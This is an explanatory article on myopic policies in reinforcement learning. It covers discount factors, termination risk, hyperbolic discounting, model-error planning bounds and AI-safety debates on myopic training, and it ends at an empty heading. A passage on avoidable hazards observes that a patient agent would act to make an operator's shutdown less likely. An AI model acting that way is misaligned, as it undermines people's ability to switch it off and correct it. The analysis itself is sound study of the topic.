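# Short-Horizon and Myopic Policies in AI Agents Trained under Scarce, Uncertain or Adversarial Conditions

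## What does it mean for a trained agent to be short-sighted?

A short-sighted (or myopic) policy is a way of acting that gives up larger later rewards for smaller sooner ones, or that ignores consequences beyond a short window. The idea matters in machine learning, where engineers train software agents by reward and must decide how far ahead to count rewards, and in AI safety, where some researchers hope that an agent with no stake in the future would be easier to trust. Whether harsh training conditions (runs that may end without warning, a poorly known environment, opponents, scarce resources) push agents towards such policies is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one. Both parts require separate terms for the several properties that "short-sighted" can describe, because an agent often has some of them without the others.

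### Rewards, returns and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent observes a state (for a delivery robot, say, its position and battery charge), picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The environment then moves to a new state. A policy is the rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is a weighted sum of the rewards from now on:

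G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. When γ = 1, a reward a thousand steps away counts as much as an immediate one. When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls such an agent "completely myopic". Values just below 1 slightly favor reaching rewards sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it takes 15 steps to reach, and 0.84 if it takes 17.

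The discount factor γ is usually summarized by the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the time scale over which future rewards remain significant. A reward's weight declines gradually with delay, so rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps and keeps 37% of it after 100. Because the horizon is measured in steps, its length in seconds depends on how fast the agent acts. In one of Murphy's examples, an agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 has a horizon of two seconds.

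A low discount factor (γ) in a training script doesn't necessarily reflect a view about how much the future matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when rewards are bounded, a γ below 1 keeps the return finite in tasks that never end and gives the standard algorithms strong convergence guarantees. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares how different sciences treat delay and observes that reinforcement learning researchers mostly treat γ as a setting to choose for computational convenience.

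An episode is a single bounded run of training. The return is the sum of the rewards within that episode.

### Two forks

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use two tiny environments to show how γ changes the best choice. In the "trap-jackpot fork" the left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays nothing until a jackpot of 200 arrives four steps later. The left branch is worth 10 whatever γ is, and the right branch is worth 200γ⁴. The two are equal when γ⁴ = 1/20, which gives γ ≈ 0.47. Below that value the best policy takes the 10, and above it the best policy waits. (Samiei and colleagues put the switch at 0.5, which fits their table's steps of 0.1.)

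The effective horizon at the switching point is only 1.9 steps, yet the jackpot is four steps away. The jackpot's reward is twenty times larger, which offsets its weight of one twentieth. The effective horizon is therefore useful for comparing agents, but it is a poor guide to any single choice.

The trap-jackpot fork fits the ordinary picture of impatience, in which an agent with a low γ chooses the near reward and one with a high γ chooses the far one. The "hazard fork" doesn't fit this picture. Its left branch also gives a reward of 10 immediately, but its right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ².

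| γ | Left branch (both forks) | Right branch, trap-jackpot | Right branch, hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.02 | 4.50 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1.62 | 10.50 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.50 | 12.50 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 48.02 | 10.50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 131.22 | 4.50 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 200.00 | 0.00 |

The right branch has the higher discounted value only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, the two solutions of 50γ − 50γ² = 10. An agent with γ = 0.1 takes the 10 because the 50 is too far off to count for much. An agent with γ = 0.9 also takes the 10, because it gives nearly full weight to the loss that follows the 50. Their choices at this fork alone don't distinguish them, even though one has an effective horizon of about one step and the other of ten. An agent with γ between the two thresholds takes the right branch and incurs the loss, because it gives enough weight to the 50 but too little to the loss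 that follows.

Even in the trap-jackpot case, an agent that goes for the near reward first does not necessarily give anything up. Samiei and colleagues describe a variation in which the agent can collect both rewards in one episode and the jackpot never expires. In that variation, picking up the small reward on the way to the jackpot saves walking. Taking the small reward first puts the agent at a disadvantage only when the jackpot disappears after a time limit.

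### Four places where a horizon can sit

An agent can take the 10 in the trap-jackpot fork for reasons other than a low γ in its objective.

The length of the episode can make an agent short-sighted. If every training run stops after three steps, the 200 never enters the return, and a learner with γ = 1 is right to take the 10. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists tasks with a fixed number of steps and tasks that end in a terminal state separately from endless discounted tasks. With γ = 1, only the length of the run limits which rewards count, and Murphy notes that one can use this setting when the number of steps is known in advance.

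Limited planning depth can also make an agent short-sighted. Planning means computing the best policy from a known model of the environment. A classical method, value iteration, starts from a rough estimate of what each action in each state is worth, then repeatedly replaces each estimate with the immediate reward plus γ times the best estimate at the next state. Each sweep passes information about a reward back by one step. In the fork example, if all estimates start at zero, the right branch still looks worthless after four sweeps, and the 200 is first counted on the fifth. A planner that stops after four sweeps therefore takes the 10, even with γ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues show that the error in the estimates shrinks by at least a factor of γ per sweep, so the number of sweeps needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. An agent trained to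 value distant rewards may therefore still act short-sightedly if it has too little computation to plan for them.

An agent can also look ahead while placing no value on later rewards. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, calls this indifference to later rewards "value myopia". It argues that a model trained to predict text should be expected to look ahead because doing so helps it predict the present, but that language-model training pushes against value myopia.

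Short-sightedness can also describe the behaviour of the finished policy. γ and the episode length shape the policy during training, but the finished policy is just a rule for turning states into actions. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an Alignment Forum post, distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and argues that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it. In its toy example, pressing a button gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. Training that counts only the current episode favours pressing, so a reward-maximising agent that refrains is presumably responding to something outside its training objective. In ordinary tasks, one episode has no effect on the next, so an agent that weighs later episodes and an agent that ignores them can behave identically throughout training.

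METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. This measures ability rather than patience, so it doesn't belong in any of these four places.

### Conditions that look like short-sightedness

Risk aversion is the easiest to confuse with impatience, because waiting usually adds uncertainty. Tannira and Bettencourt analyze a reward that grows at an average rate g with volatility σ. For an agent with risk aversion η, the effective growth rate is only g − ησ²/2. If growth averages 5% per step, volatility is 0.2 and η = 2, the effective rate is 1%. An agent that discounts at 2% per step would wait for a reward growing at a sure 5% but not for this one, even though its discount rate is the same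 in both cases.

Too little exploration is harder to separate from short-sightedness, because impatience can cause it. In another example from the same paper, a safe lever pays F on every pull. A second lever pays 1 on every pull if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The agent starts with a probability ψ that the second lever is good, and one pull reveals whether it is. Trying it is worthwhile when F is less than ψ/(1−γ+γψ). With F = 0.5 and ψ = 0.2, that requires γ above 0.75. An impatient agent therefore stays with the safe lever because the benefit of the information would come too late. But a learner with γ = 0.99 also stays with the safe lever if its exploration rule never led it to try the second one. Similarly, a learner at the trap-jackpot fork may never have walked to the end of the right branch. If either learner were shown the better payoff, its behaviour should change without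 any change in γ.

The third case is inability. Suppose an agent has γ = 1 but completes each of the four steps to the jackpot only with probability s, and one slip loses everything. Waiting is then worth 200s⁴, which is the discounting formula with s in place of γ, so the better choice switches at the same value, 0.47. If s is below that, the agent should take the 10, even though it is perfectly patient.

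### Why one choice cannot separate impatience from doubt

The same substitution works for any reason to expect that the later reward won't come, such as the run ending, a rival getting there first, or the reward spoiling. If the agent expects the reward to survive each step with probability s and discounts by γ, it values waiting at the fork at 200(γs)⁴. If it takes the 10 instead, we can infer that γs is below about 0.47, assuming it chooses the option it values more. We can't infer which factor is responsible, because an agent would make the same choice with γ = 0.45 and s = 1, with γ = 1 and s = 0.45, or with both at 0.67.

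An experimenter can separate an agent's discount factor γ from the probability s that a reward survives each step by changing s alone. This means making the later reward certain, confirming that the agent's expectations have adjusted, and checking whether its choice changes. Testing more delays does not help if the risk per step is constant, because a reward at delay t has weight (γs)ᵗ, so choices at every delay depend on the same product γs. A risk of unknown size would be detectable this way, since it bends the discount curve into the hyperbolic shape familiar from studies of people and animals.

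Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule for such decisions is to wait while the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate, and to collect when the two rates meet. At the fork, going from 10 to 200 in four steps is a logarithmic growth rate of about 0.75 per step. The discount rate in the same terms is −ln γ, which reaches 0.75 at γ ≈ 0.47, as before. Because only the difference between the two rates affects the decision, slower growth of the reward is, in their words, "observationally equivalent to faster discounting". They expect the same person to look more impatient about food, which perishes, than about money, which can earn interest. They advise experimenters to vary the growth, volatility and perishability of rewards separately from the hazards. Their argument is mathematical and doesn't depend on how people or animals behave, so it should carry over to trained agents.

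A short-sighted agent can also be mistaken for a patient one. *Open Problems with Myopia* changes its button so that the −10 falls on every agent past time step 1,000. Suppose an agent values only its present reward but isn't sure which step it is at. If it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it should leave the button alone, simply to avoid the penalty itself.

Unlike a psychologist, an experimenter studying an artificial agent can look up the discount factor γ in the training code. This shows how the training objective weighted later rewards, but not what the agent learned to expect. An agent trained where later rewards often vanished may keep acting as if they will vanish in an environment where they never do, and this looks just like a preference for sooner rewards. If the agent is still learning, enough experience of later rewards arriving should correct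 the false expectation, while a real time preference would remain. Once training is over, the two may be very hard to tell apart.

### Three claims

Findings about short horizons support one of three claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that a short horizon is optimal in some environment, which can be shown by hand calculation. If every run ends before the jackpot arrives, taking the reward of 10 is the best policy, so an agent that takes it has not made a mistake or shown a short-sighted trait.

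A different claim is that a short horizon helps a limited learner score better, even when the score counts distant rewards in full. In one task by Samiei and colleagues, an agent has up to 5,000 steps to collect 40 items scattered over a 25-by-25 grid. The main measure is total undiscounted reward, yet the agent did best when it learned with effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps. The discount factor used for learning is separate from the one used for evaluation. Lowering the first helped because of how this algorithm learns, so a better algorithm or more data might remove the gain.

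The strongest claim is that training makes an agent short-sighted in a way that persists in other environments. Neither a proof of optimality nor a good score in the training environment can establish this. An agent that took the earlier reward because waiting was dangerous may start to wait once waiting is safe, as a far-sighted agent would. A test for persistence would move the trained agent to a setting where the later reward is larger, certain and within its abilities, and check whether it still takes the earlier one.

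## Does the risk of being cut off make an agent discount the future?

An agent that may not last long enough to collect a later reward has a reason to prefer an earlier one, however patient it is. A run can stop because a battery fails, an operator switches the agent off, or the training code ends episodes at random. If the chance of stopping is the same at every step and the agent cannot change it, the risk affects the best policy exactly as a lower discount factor would.

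### A constant chance of termination

Suppose that at every step there is a chance h that the run ends before the next one. The survival probability s from the trap-jackpot fork is then 1−h, so the expected contribution of a reward r that lies t steps away is

γᵗ(1−h)ᵗr = [γ(1−h)]ᵗr

If an agent has a constant probability h of being cut off at each step, its effective discount factor falls from γ to γ(1−h). With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.01, the discount factor becomes 0.9801, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

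| Chance of termination per step | Effective horizon, γ = 0.9 | Effective horizon, γ = 0.99 | Effective horizon, γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | unlimited |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

A 1% risk of being cut off at each step roughly halves the horizon of an agent with γ = 0.99 but barely shortens that of an agent with γ = 0.9, which already gave little weight to distant rewards.

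Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) state in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that discounting by γ without any risk gives every action in every state the same expected value, under every policy, as not discounting but facing a 1−γ chance of termination at each step. So an agent trained with γ = 1 in runs that have a 1% chance of ending at each step should learn the same policy as one trained with γ = 0.99 in runs that never end, if both learn perfectly. Their training data would differ, though. A reward of 1 a hundred steps away reaches the first agent in full in 37% of runs and not at all in the rest, while it adds 0.37 to the second agent's return in every run. The first agent therefore probably needs more runs to estimate the average, which is the same for both.

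The equivalence also means that an engineer can count the same risk twice. If deployed runs fail 2% of the time per step, γ = 0.98 accounts for this in training runs that never fail. If the training runs also fail at the same rate, the two factors multiply to about 0.96, which shortens the horizon from 50 steps to about 25.

### How long to wait

Whether a given risk changes a decision depends on what the agent gains by waiting. Tannira and Bettencourt write the value of collecting at time τ as the reward R(τ) multiplied by a discount function G(τ), which falls as τ grows. This value rises as long as R grows at a faster percentage rate than G shrinks, so their rule is to wait until the reward's growth rate falls to the discount rate. A hazard rate λ (the chance of loss per unit of time, almost equal to h when small) adds to any discount rate the agent already has.

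If a reward grows from zero by the same amount each step, like fruit piling up under a tree, its proportional growth rate after τ steps is 1/τ. An agent with no impatience of its own should collect the reward when that rate falls to the risk of being cut off at each step, which happens after 20 steps if the risk is 5% and after 50 if it is 2%.

When a reward grows by a constant percentage, the agent should either collect it at once or never collect it. If the reward grows at 5% per step and the hazard is 6%, the agent should collect at once. If the hazard is 4%, it should never collect, because the expected value keeps rising by about 1% per step. After 100 steps, the chance that the run is still going is less than 2%, but the expected value is 2.7 times its starting value. Few people would accept that gamble, and neither would a risk-averse agent. The exact match between termination risk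 and discounting therefore holds for an agent that maximises expected reward, which is what standard reinforcement learning trains agents to do.

### When the agent doesn't know the hazard

An agent may know that runs end early without knowing how often. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what this does to the value of delayed rewards. If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). Suppose the agent's belief about λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, which treats low hazards as the most likely and higher ones as progressively less so. Averaging the survival chance over this belief gives

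∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

This is the weight that hyperbolic discounting gives to a reward at delay t. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that the agent in this derivation values each reward solely at its statistical expectation, with no added dislike of waiting.

With k = 0.05, an agent that is uncertain about the hazard gives a reward 20 steps away a weight of 0.50, while an agent certain that the hazard is 5% gives it 0.37. At 100 steps, the weights are 0.17 and 0.007. The average hazard is the same in both cases. For a fixed average, uncertainty about the hazard lengthens the agent's horizon, because the hazard might be close to zero and distant rewards would then be fairly safe.

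Uncertainty about the hazard rate can greatly lengthen the optimal wait. Tannira and Bettencourt use a gamma distribution of hazards, which includes Sozou's exponential case at shape n = 1 and approaches certainty about the rate as n grows. For the steadily accumulating reward and an average hazard of 5%, their formulas give an optimal wait of 20·n/(n−1) steps, or about 20 steps when the agent is nearly certain of the rate and 40 at n = 2. At n = 1 the agent should never collect, but this result reflects the weight the exponential distribution gives to hazards near zero more than it describes sensible behaviour.

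### Preference reversals, and whether they are mistakes

With hyperbolic weights, an agent's preference between two rewards can change when both are delayed equally. For example, with k = 0.05, a reward of 10 available now beats a reward of 15 available in 20 steps, which is worth only 7.5. If both are delayed by another 60 steps, the 10 is worth 2.5 and the 15 is worth 3, so the agent prefers the 15. An agent certain of a 5% hazard would choose the 10 in both cases, because under exponential weights an equal added delay doesn't change the ranking.

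Dasgupta and Maskin point out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* that Sozou's model does not predict that an agent will plan to wait for the 15 and then switch to the 10 when it comes within reach. The model compares two separate choices, one near and one distant, both made with the same beliefs. But long survival is evidence of a low hazard, so after 60 steps the agent's estimate has dropped from 5% to k/(1+60k), which is 1.25%. The 15 is now worth 12, and the agent keeps to its plan. It would reverse its choice only if it went back to its original beliefs at every step, as it would if its designer gave it a fixed hyperbolic curve and restarted the clock each time.

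A falling hazard doesn't make an agent change its mind either, as long as the agent knows it is falling. The risk between two fixed dates is the same whether the agent considers it a month or a day ahead.

Dasgupta and Maskin explain real changes of mind by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive, rather than whether it will. In an example of their model with illustrative numbers, a blackbird must choose between a raspberry bush and a blackberry bush too far apart to watch together. The raspberries are worth 8 and should ripen at step 10, while the blackberries are worth 10 and should ripen at step 20. Crows may strip either bush, at a hazard rate of 5% per step, and either fruit has a 4% chance of ripening at any given step before its due date. At the start the blackberries are worth slightly more, 5.8 against 5.4, mainly because they will probably ripen early. If neither bush has ripened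 by step 10, the bird should switch to the raspberries, because they are due immediately and worth the full 8, while the blackberries are worth 7.3.

A bird that understood the odds would not want to prevent this switch, so it is not a failure of self-control. Switching becomes a mistake when the habit carries over to a setting with fixed times, which is how Dasgupta and Maskin interpret a group of pigeon experiments. The pigeons chose between a small early portion of food and a larger late one, both at fixed times, and could change their choice partway. Many that first chose the larger portion later switched to the smaller. Over repeated rounds, a large share of these birds learned to peck a third key that removed the option of switching. On this interpretation, the birds' impatience evolved to suit uncertain timing and persisted when the timing was certain, until experience taught many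 of them to remove the option of switching. The experiments fit this account but do not rule out others, because nobody measured the conditions in which the birds' preferences supposedly evolved.

### Training agents with uncertain hazards

Fedus and colleagues applied Sozou's result to deep reinforcement learning. The environment draws a hidden hazard rate at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. They showed that when these rates follow an exponential distribution, an agent that doesn't discount assigns the same values as an agent that faces no hazard and discounts hyperbolically. Other distributions correspond to other discount curves. A designer who expects unpredictable interruptions in use could therefore train an agent without interruptions and account for the risk through discounting.

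Hyperbolic discounting is awkward to implement because standard algorithms update a value from the value one step later, multiplied by a constant γ. A hyperbolic curve has no such constant. Fedus and colleagues got around this with an identity:

∫₀¹ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1+kt)

A hyperbolic weight is thus an average of exponential ones. They trained a single network to estimate values for many discount factors, each by the usual method, and then combined the estimates in a weighted sum. The estimates share most of the network's computation, so each additional horizon adds little more.

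They first tested the method in Pathworld, where the agent makes a single decision about which path to take. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at its end, so longer paths offer larger rewards but carry more risk. The agents trained without hazards, then were tested on undiscounted rewards with hazards drawn from the exponential distribution with mean 0.05. An agent certain of a 5% hazard would take path 3, which is nine steps long, but under the true distribution paths 4 and 5, which are 16 and 25 steps long, tie for best. Here too, ignoring uncertainty about the hazard would make an agent too short-sighted.

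The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.002. The best agent with a single discount factor, γ = 0.975, had an error of 0.566 but still picked the right path, so its worse estimates did not change its decision in this test. Fedus and colleagues argue that the errors would matter if the best path were unavailable. The hyperbolic agent's advantage also depended on roughly correct assumptions about the hazard. When it assumed half the true average hazard, its error rose to 0.814, worse than that of the best single discount factor. When the true hazards came from a uniform distribution, its lead narrowed, with an error of 0.235 against 0.266 for the best single discount factor.

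The results were different on Atari video games. Fedus and colleagues added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent of the time, and its scores improved on 14 of 19 games. But a control agent that learned about the same set of horizons and chose its actions with one ordinary discount factor did nearly as well. The gain seems to have come from learning about several horizons at once, which helped the network learn, rather than from acting on hyperbolic preferences. With three training runs per game, though, small differences between the two agents would have been hard to detect.

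In *Hyperbolically Discounted Advantage Estimation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2022) tested hyperbolic discounting on Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. An agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then faces levels it has never seen. The researchers sampled 1,000 episodes from each of eight games and found that episode lengths varied widely, which they took as a sign of uncertain hazard. Their agent learned values for five discount factors and combined them hyperbolically. It beat a standard method with one discount factor by up to 200%, and they report good performance on more than half of the tasks.

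This gain is hard to attribute to the discounting because Nafi and colleagues did not include a control agent with five horizons and ordinary preferences. The Atari result suggests that such an agent might have achieved much of the same gain. Variation in episode length is also a loose measure of hazard, since a short episode can mean either that the agent died or that it finished the level quickly.

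Neither team varied the risk of termination during training to see whether higher risk produced more impatient agents. Pathworld's agents faced no hazard until the test, and the Procgen comparison changed the discounting while keeping the games the same. The experiments support the claims that an agent can learn hyperbolic values and that learning many horizons can raise scores. The claim that termination risk in training should lower the value of distant rewards rests on the mathematics.

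### When the agent can change its own risk

The mathematics so far assumes that the agent's actions don't affect the hazard. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge that the hazard may instead depend on both the environment and the policy, since an agent that walks into dangerous places will die more often. In that case, no single discount factor can represent the risk.

Suppose a machine earns 1 per step and has a 0.02 probability of breaking down permanently at each step, so its expected total income is 50. Maintenance lowers its income to 0.8 per step but halves the breakdown probability to 0.01, which raises the expected total to 80. An agent with γ = 1 should therefore choose maintenance. If the designer instead removes breakdowns from training and sets γ = 0.98 to represent them, maintenance only reduces the discounted total in training, from 50 to 40, and the agent learns to skip it.

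If breakdowns stay in the environment and the agent also discounts, maintenance raises its discounted return only when γ is above about 0.97. An agent with γ = 0.9 has a discounted return of 8.5 without maintenance and 7.3 with it, so it skips maintenance, which leaves the risk at 2% and its expected life short. A more patient agent gives up some reward at every step in order to survive. An observer who watched only the first few steps would see it collect less reward and might not recognise this as far-sighted. If the danger is an operator who might switch the agent off, the equivalent of maintenance is acting to make a shutdown less likely.

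Avoidable danger therefore makes a patient agent more cautious, and only the danger that remains after it has taken every worthwhile precaution acts as a discount. Early in training, an agent that often falls off ledges rarely survives long enough to reach distant rewards. As it improves, its hazard falls and its effective horizon grows. The hazard can also rise again. Fedus and colleagues note that safe states can become dangerous when a network forgets what it has learned, or when exploration takes the agent somewhere new. An agent could also settle for near rewards while it still dies often, and never discover that its improved skills have made the distant ones reachable.

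### When every step has a cost

Termination normally leaves the agent with zero reward from then on. This lowers its total reward if the rewards ahead would have been positive and raises it if they would have been negative.

Negative rewards alone make no difference when the agent can't influence the hazard, because adding or subtracting the same amount from every step's reward changes the value of every policy equally and preserves their ranking. The ranking can change once the agent has some control over when the run ends. If an agent loses 1 per step until the run ends, with no discounting, its expected total loss is 100 at a termination risk of 1% per step and only 10 at a risk of 10%, so it does better by seeking out danger.

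Many tasks have costs first and a payoff at the end. In these tasks, even an unavoidable hazard can lead an agent to quit, because the risk of termination reduces the expected value of the late payoff by a larger share than it reduces the expected early costs. Suppose a delivery takes 20 steps at a cost of 1 each and then pays 30, and the agent may stop at any time without penalty. Without risk, the delivery is worth 10. With a 2% chance of termination per step, it is worth 3.4. With a 5% chance, it is worth −2.1, so the agent should not start. The break-even risk is about 3.6% per step.

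Losses that come last have the opposite effect. At the hazard fork, the right branch gives a reward of 50 and then a loss of 50. An agent with γ = 1 and an even chance of termination at each step values that branch at 12.5, more than the sure 10 on the left, because half of the runs that collect the 50 end before the loss arrives. Tannira and Bettencourt derive the general result that an agent should put off a loss for as long as the loss grows more slowly than the discount rate, which they compare with runaway debt. By the same reasoning, an agent that expects to be switched off soon has less reason to avoid damage that appears late.

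### Mortality in animals and people

Biologists have long used the risk of death to explain impatience, with models closely related to those above. In the evolutionary theory that Tannira and Bettencourt review, the natural discount rate is the death rate plus the population's growth rate. The growth rate is included because offspring born later make up a smaller share of a growing population. An organism should delay maturity as long as its fertility grows faster with age than this discount rate. Higher mortality therefore favours earlier reproduction and, in one standard model of growth, a smaller adult body.

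When juveniles and adults die at different rates, only the juvenile death rate affects the discount on waiting to mature. Adult deaths lower the payoff from reproduction no matter when it begins, but they do not take away the reward during the wait. Similarly, a termination risk that starts only after a trained agent has made its choice and collected its reward gives the agent no reason to hurry.

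Mortality alone is much too weak to explain measured impatience, since it predicts discount rates one to two orders of magnitude below those observed in animals and people, as Tannira and Bettencourt note from earlier work. In their own example of a human-like life history, fertility peaks at 27.2 years, and discounting for death and population growth lowers the age at which extra fertility is most valuable only to 26.4. They suggest that other causes fill the gap, including missed opportunities while waiting, fluctuating rewards, and nearness to subsistence. They show how each could produce steep apparent discounting but do not fit the combination to measured rates, so the explanation remains a proposal.

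The same check works on a trained agent, and is easier because the experimenter knows the termination risk. If an agent chooses a reward of 10 now over 20 in ten steps, its combined discount rate must be at least 6.9% per step. A 1% chance of termination per step explains only about a seventh of that. The rest would have to come from the training objective, mistaken expectations, or a failure to learn about the later reward.

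Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, try to explain the unexplained impatience by the way natural selection searches. They simulated a population of 500 organisms with two fitness peaks, one near and one further away in time. The organisms could not see either peak, and the population moved only because those closer to a peak were more likely to survive and reproduce. To reach the far peak, the population had to pass over the near one and give up its benefits. It did so only when the far peak was much higher and not too distant. Any uncertainty about the far reward made reaching it "extremely unlikely", even with a much larger payoff.

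Villmoare and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences are often a by-product of how selection works rather than the best response to risk. Their result depends on a population that changes through small mutations and cannot plan, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent that can calculate the odds. It more closely fits a learner that improves its policy in small steps and has already found a short-term reward. Such a learner could keep choosing that reward even when the risk of termination is far too low to justify it.

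## Does not knowing how the world works favour a short horizon?

An agent that is poor at predicting the results of its actions may earn more reward by planning only a few steps ahead, even when it runs no risk of being cut off and its designer judges it by rewards far in the future. A long plan depends on more guesses than a short one, and a planner that compares many plans tends to pick one it has overestimated because of errors in those guesses.

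Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, A and B. Each has an even chance of leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and otherwise leads to a state that gives no reward. Action A also gives an immediate reward of 0.5, so it is the better choice. The agent must estimate the chances by trying each action twice. In 31% of cases, B reaches the rewarding state more often than A. A planner with γ = 0.99 then estimates that B's future reward is worth at least 49.5 more than A's, and it picks B. A planner with γ = 0.3 always picks A, because even the most misleading sample makes its estimate of B's future reward only 0.43 higher than A's, which is less than A's immediate 0.5.

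The short horizon leads to worse choices in other environments. If B really had a 60% chance of reaching the rewarding state, its future rewards would be worth 9.9 more than A's at γ = 0.99. The planner with γ = 0.3 would still pick A, however much data it had.

### The planning-loss bound

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) expressed this trade-off as a formula in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The designer judges the agent using an evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, while the agent computes its policy using a planning discount factor, γ. The agent observes n outcomes of each action in each state, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and plans as if the estimates were correct. The planning loss is how much less value the resulting policy achieves in the real environment than the best policy would, measured with γ_eval at the state where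 the gap is largest.

If rewards are known and never negative, then with probability at least 1−δ the planning loss is no more than

R_max · (γ_eval − γ) / [(1−γ_eval)(1−γ)] + [2R_max / (1−γ)²] · √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

Here R_max is the largest possible reward per step, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal at γ under at least one set of transition probabilities.

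The first term is the bias from planning over too short a horizon. It simplifies to R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ), so it disappears when the agent plans with γ_eval. The second term is the error from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with the square of the effective planning horizon and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data.

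The table below gives the bound for an environment with 10 states, 2 actions, R_max = 1 and γ_eval = 0.99, at 95% confidence. For simplicity, it counts all 1,024 possible policies at every γ.

| Planning γ | Effective horizon | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 106.5 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 90.5 |
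| 0.95 | 20 | 146 | 101 | 86.6 | 82.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,650 | 522 | 165 | 52.2 |

The value of γ with the lowest bound, out of these four, rises from 0.5 to 0.99 as the data increase. If the number of policies stays fixed, the effective horizon that minimises the bound grows with the square root of n, so an agent needs a hundred times as much data to justify looking ten times as far ahead.

The number of policies that can be optimal also depends on γ. At γ = 0, barring ties, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in every state can be optimal, and errors in the estimated transitions can't change that. Jiang and colleagues proved that any policy that can be optimal at a low γ can also be optimal at a higher one, and that for γ close enough to 1 nearly every policy can be. They therefore compare the planning horizon to the complexity of a statistical model. A curve with many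 adjustable parameters can pass through every point of a small sample and still predict new points badly, and a planner with a long horizon can likewise fit its policy to noise in the data.

The bound is very loose. The largest possible loss in the table's environment is 100, so any entry above that guarantees nothing, and 10,000 samples of every action guarantee only that the loss is below about 95. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calculates the bound for similar environments and reports that it is lowest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples and at the full γ = 0.99 with more than 900,000. The 900,000 figure fits the table, but the 50,000 figure seems to be a mistake, because at 10,000 samples the formula already gives a lower value at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.

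### Simulations with little data

In simulations, the advantage of a shorter horizon appears with far less data than the bound suggests. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions. For each, they drew data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 random walks of ten steps, an average of 2.5 to 25 observations per state-action pair. They planned with different values of γ and judged the results at γ_eval = 0.99.

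As γ rose, policies improved steadily on the estimated model, but in the real environment they improved only up to an intermediate γ and then got worse. The best γ was higher when the planner had more data. Arumugam and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment. They also estimated that the number of policies that can be optimal in such environments rises gradually, from 1 at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99, whereas a sudden jump would have made γ a poor tool for limiting the planner.

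Arumugam and colleagues then left γ at its full value and had the planner assume that a fraction ε of its own actions would be random. This worked about as well as a shorter horizon. An intermediate ε worked best, and the best value fell as the data increased. Random actions make it harder to steer towards distant rewards, so the planner gives them less weight. The bound on the performance loss from this method is almost identical to the bias from lowering γ to γ(1−ε), much as a constant chance of termination h lowers γ to γ(1−h). They report that a third method, which restricts the search to simpler policies, also helped. Shortening the horizon is therefore only one way to get the gain, which comes from keeping the planner from exploiting errors in its model.

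Prior knowledge can take the place of data. In *POMRL* (2022), giving a planner a better starting estimate of the environment reduced its loss and raised the best γ, just as more samples did. *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon* (2024) reports that for agents that learn from recorded behaviour, a lower γ could give the best results when there were few recordings, and high values of γ did better as recordings were added. The best horizon can also differ between states. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), an agent planned less far ahead in states where its model's errors accumulated, and it learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with.

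### A low discount factor as a penalty on large values

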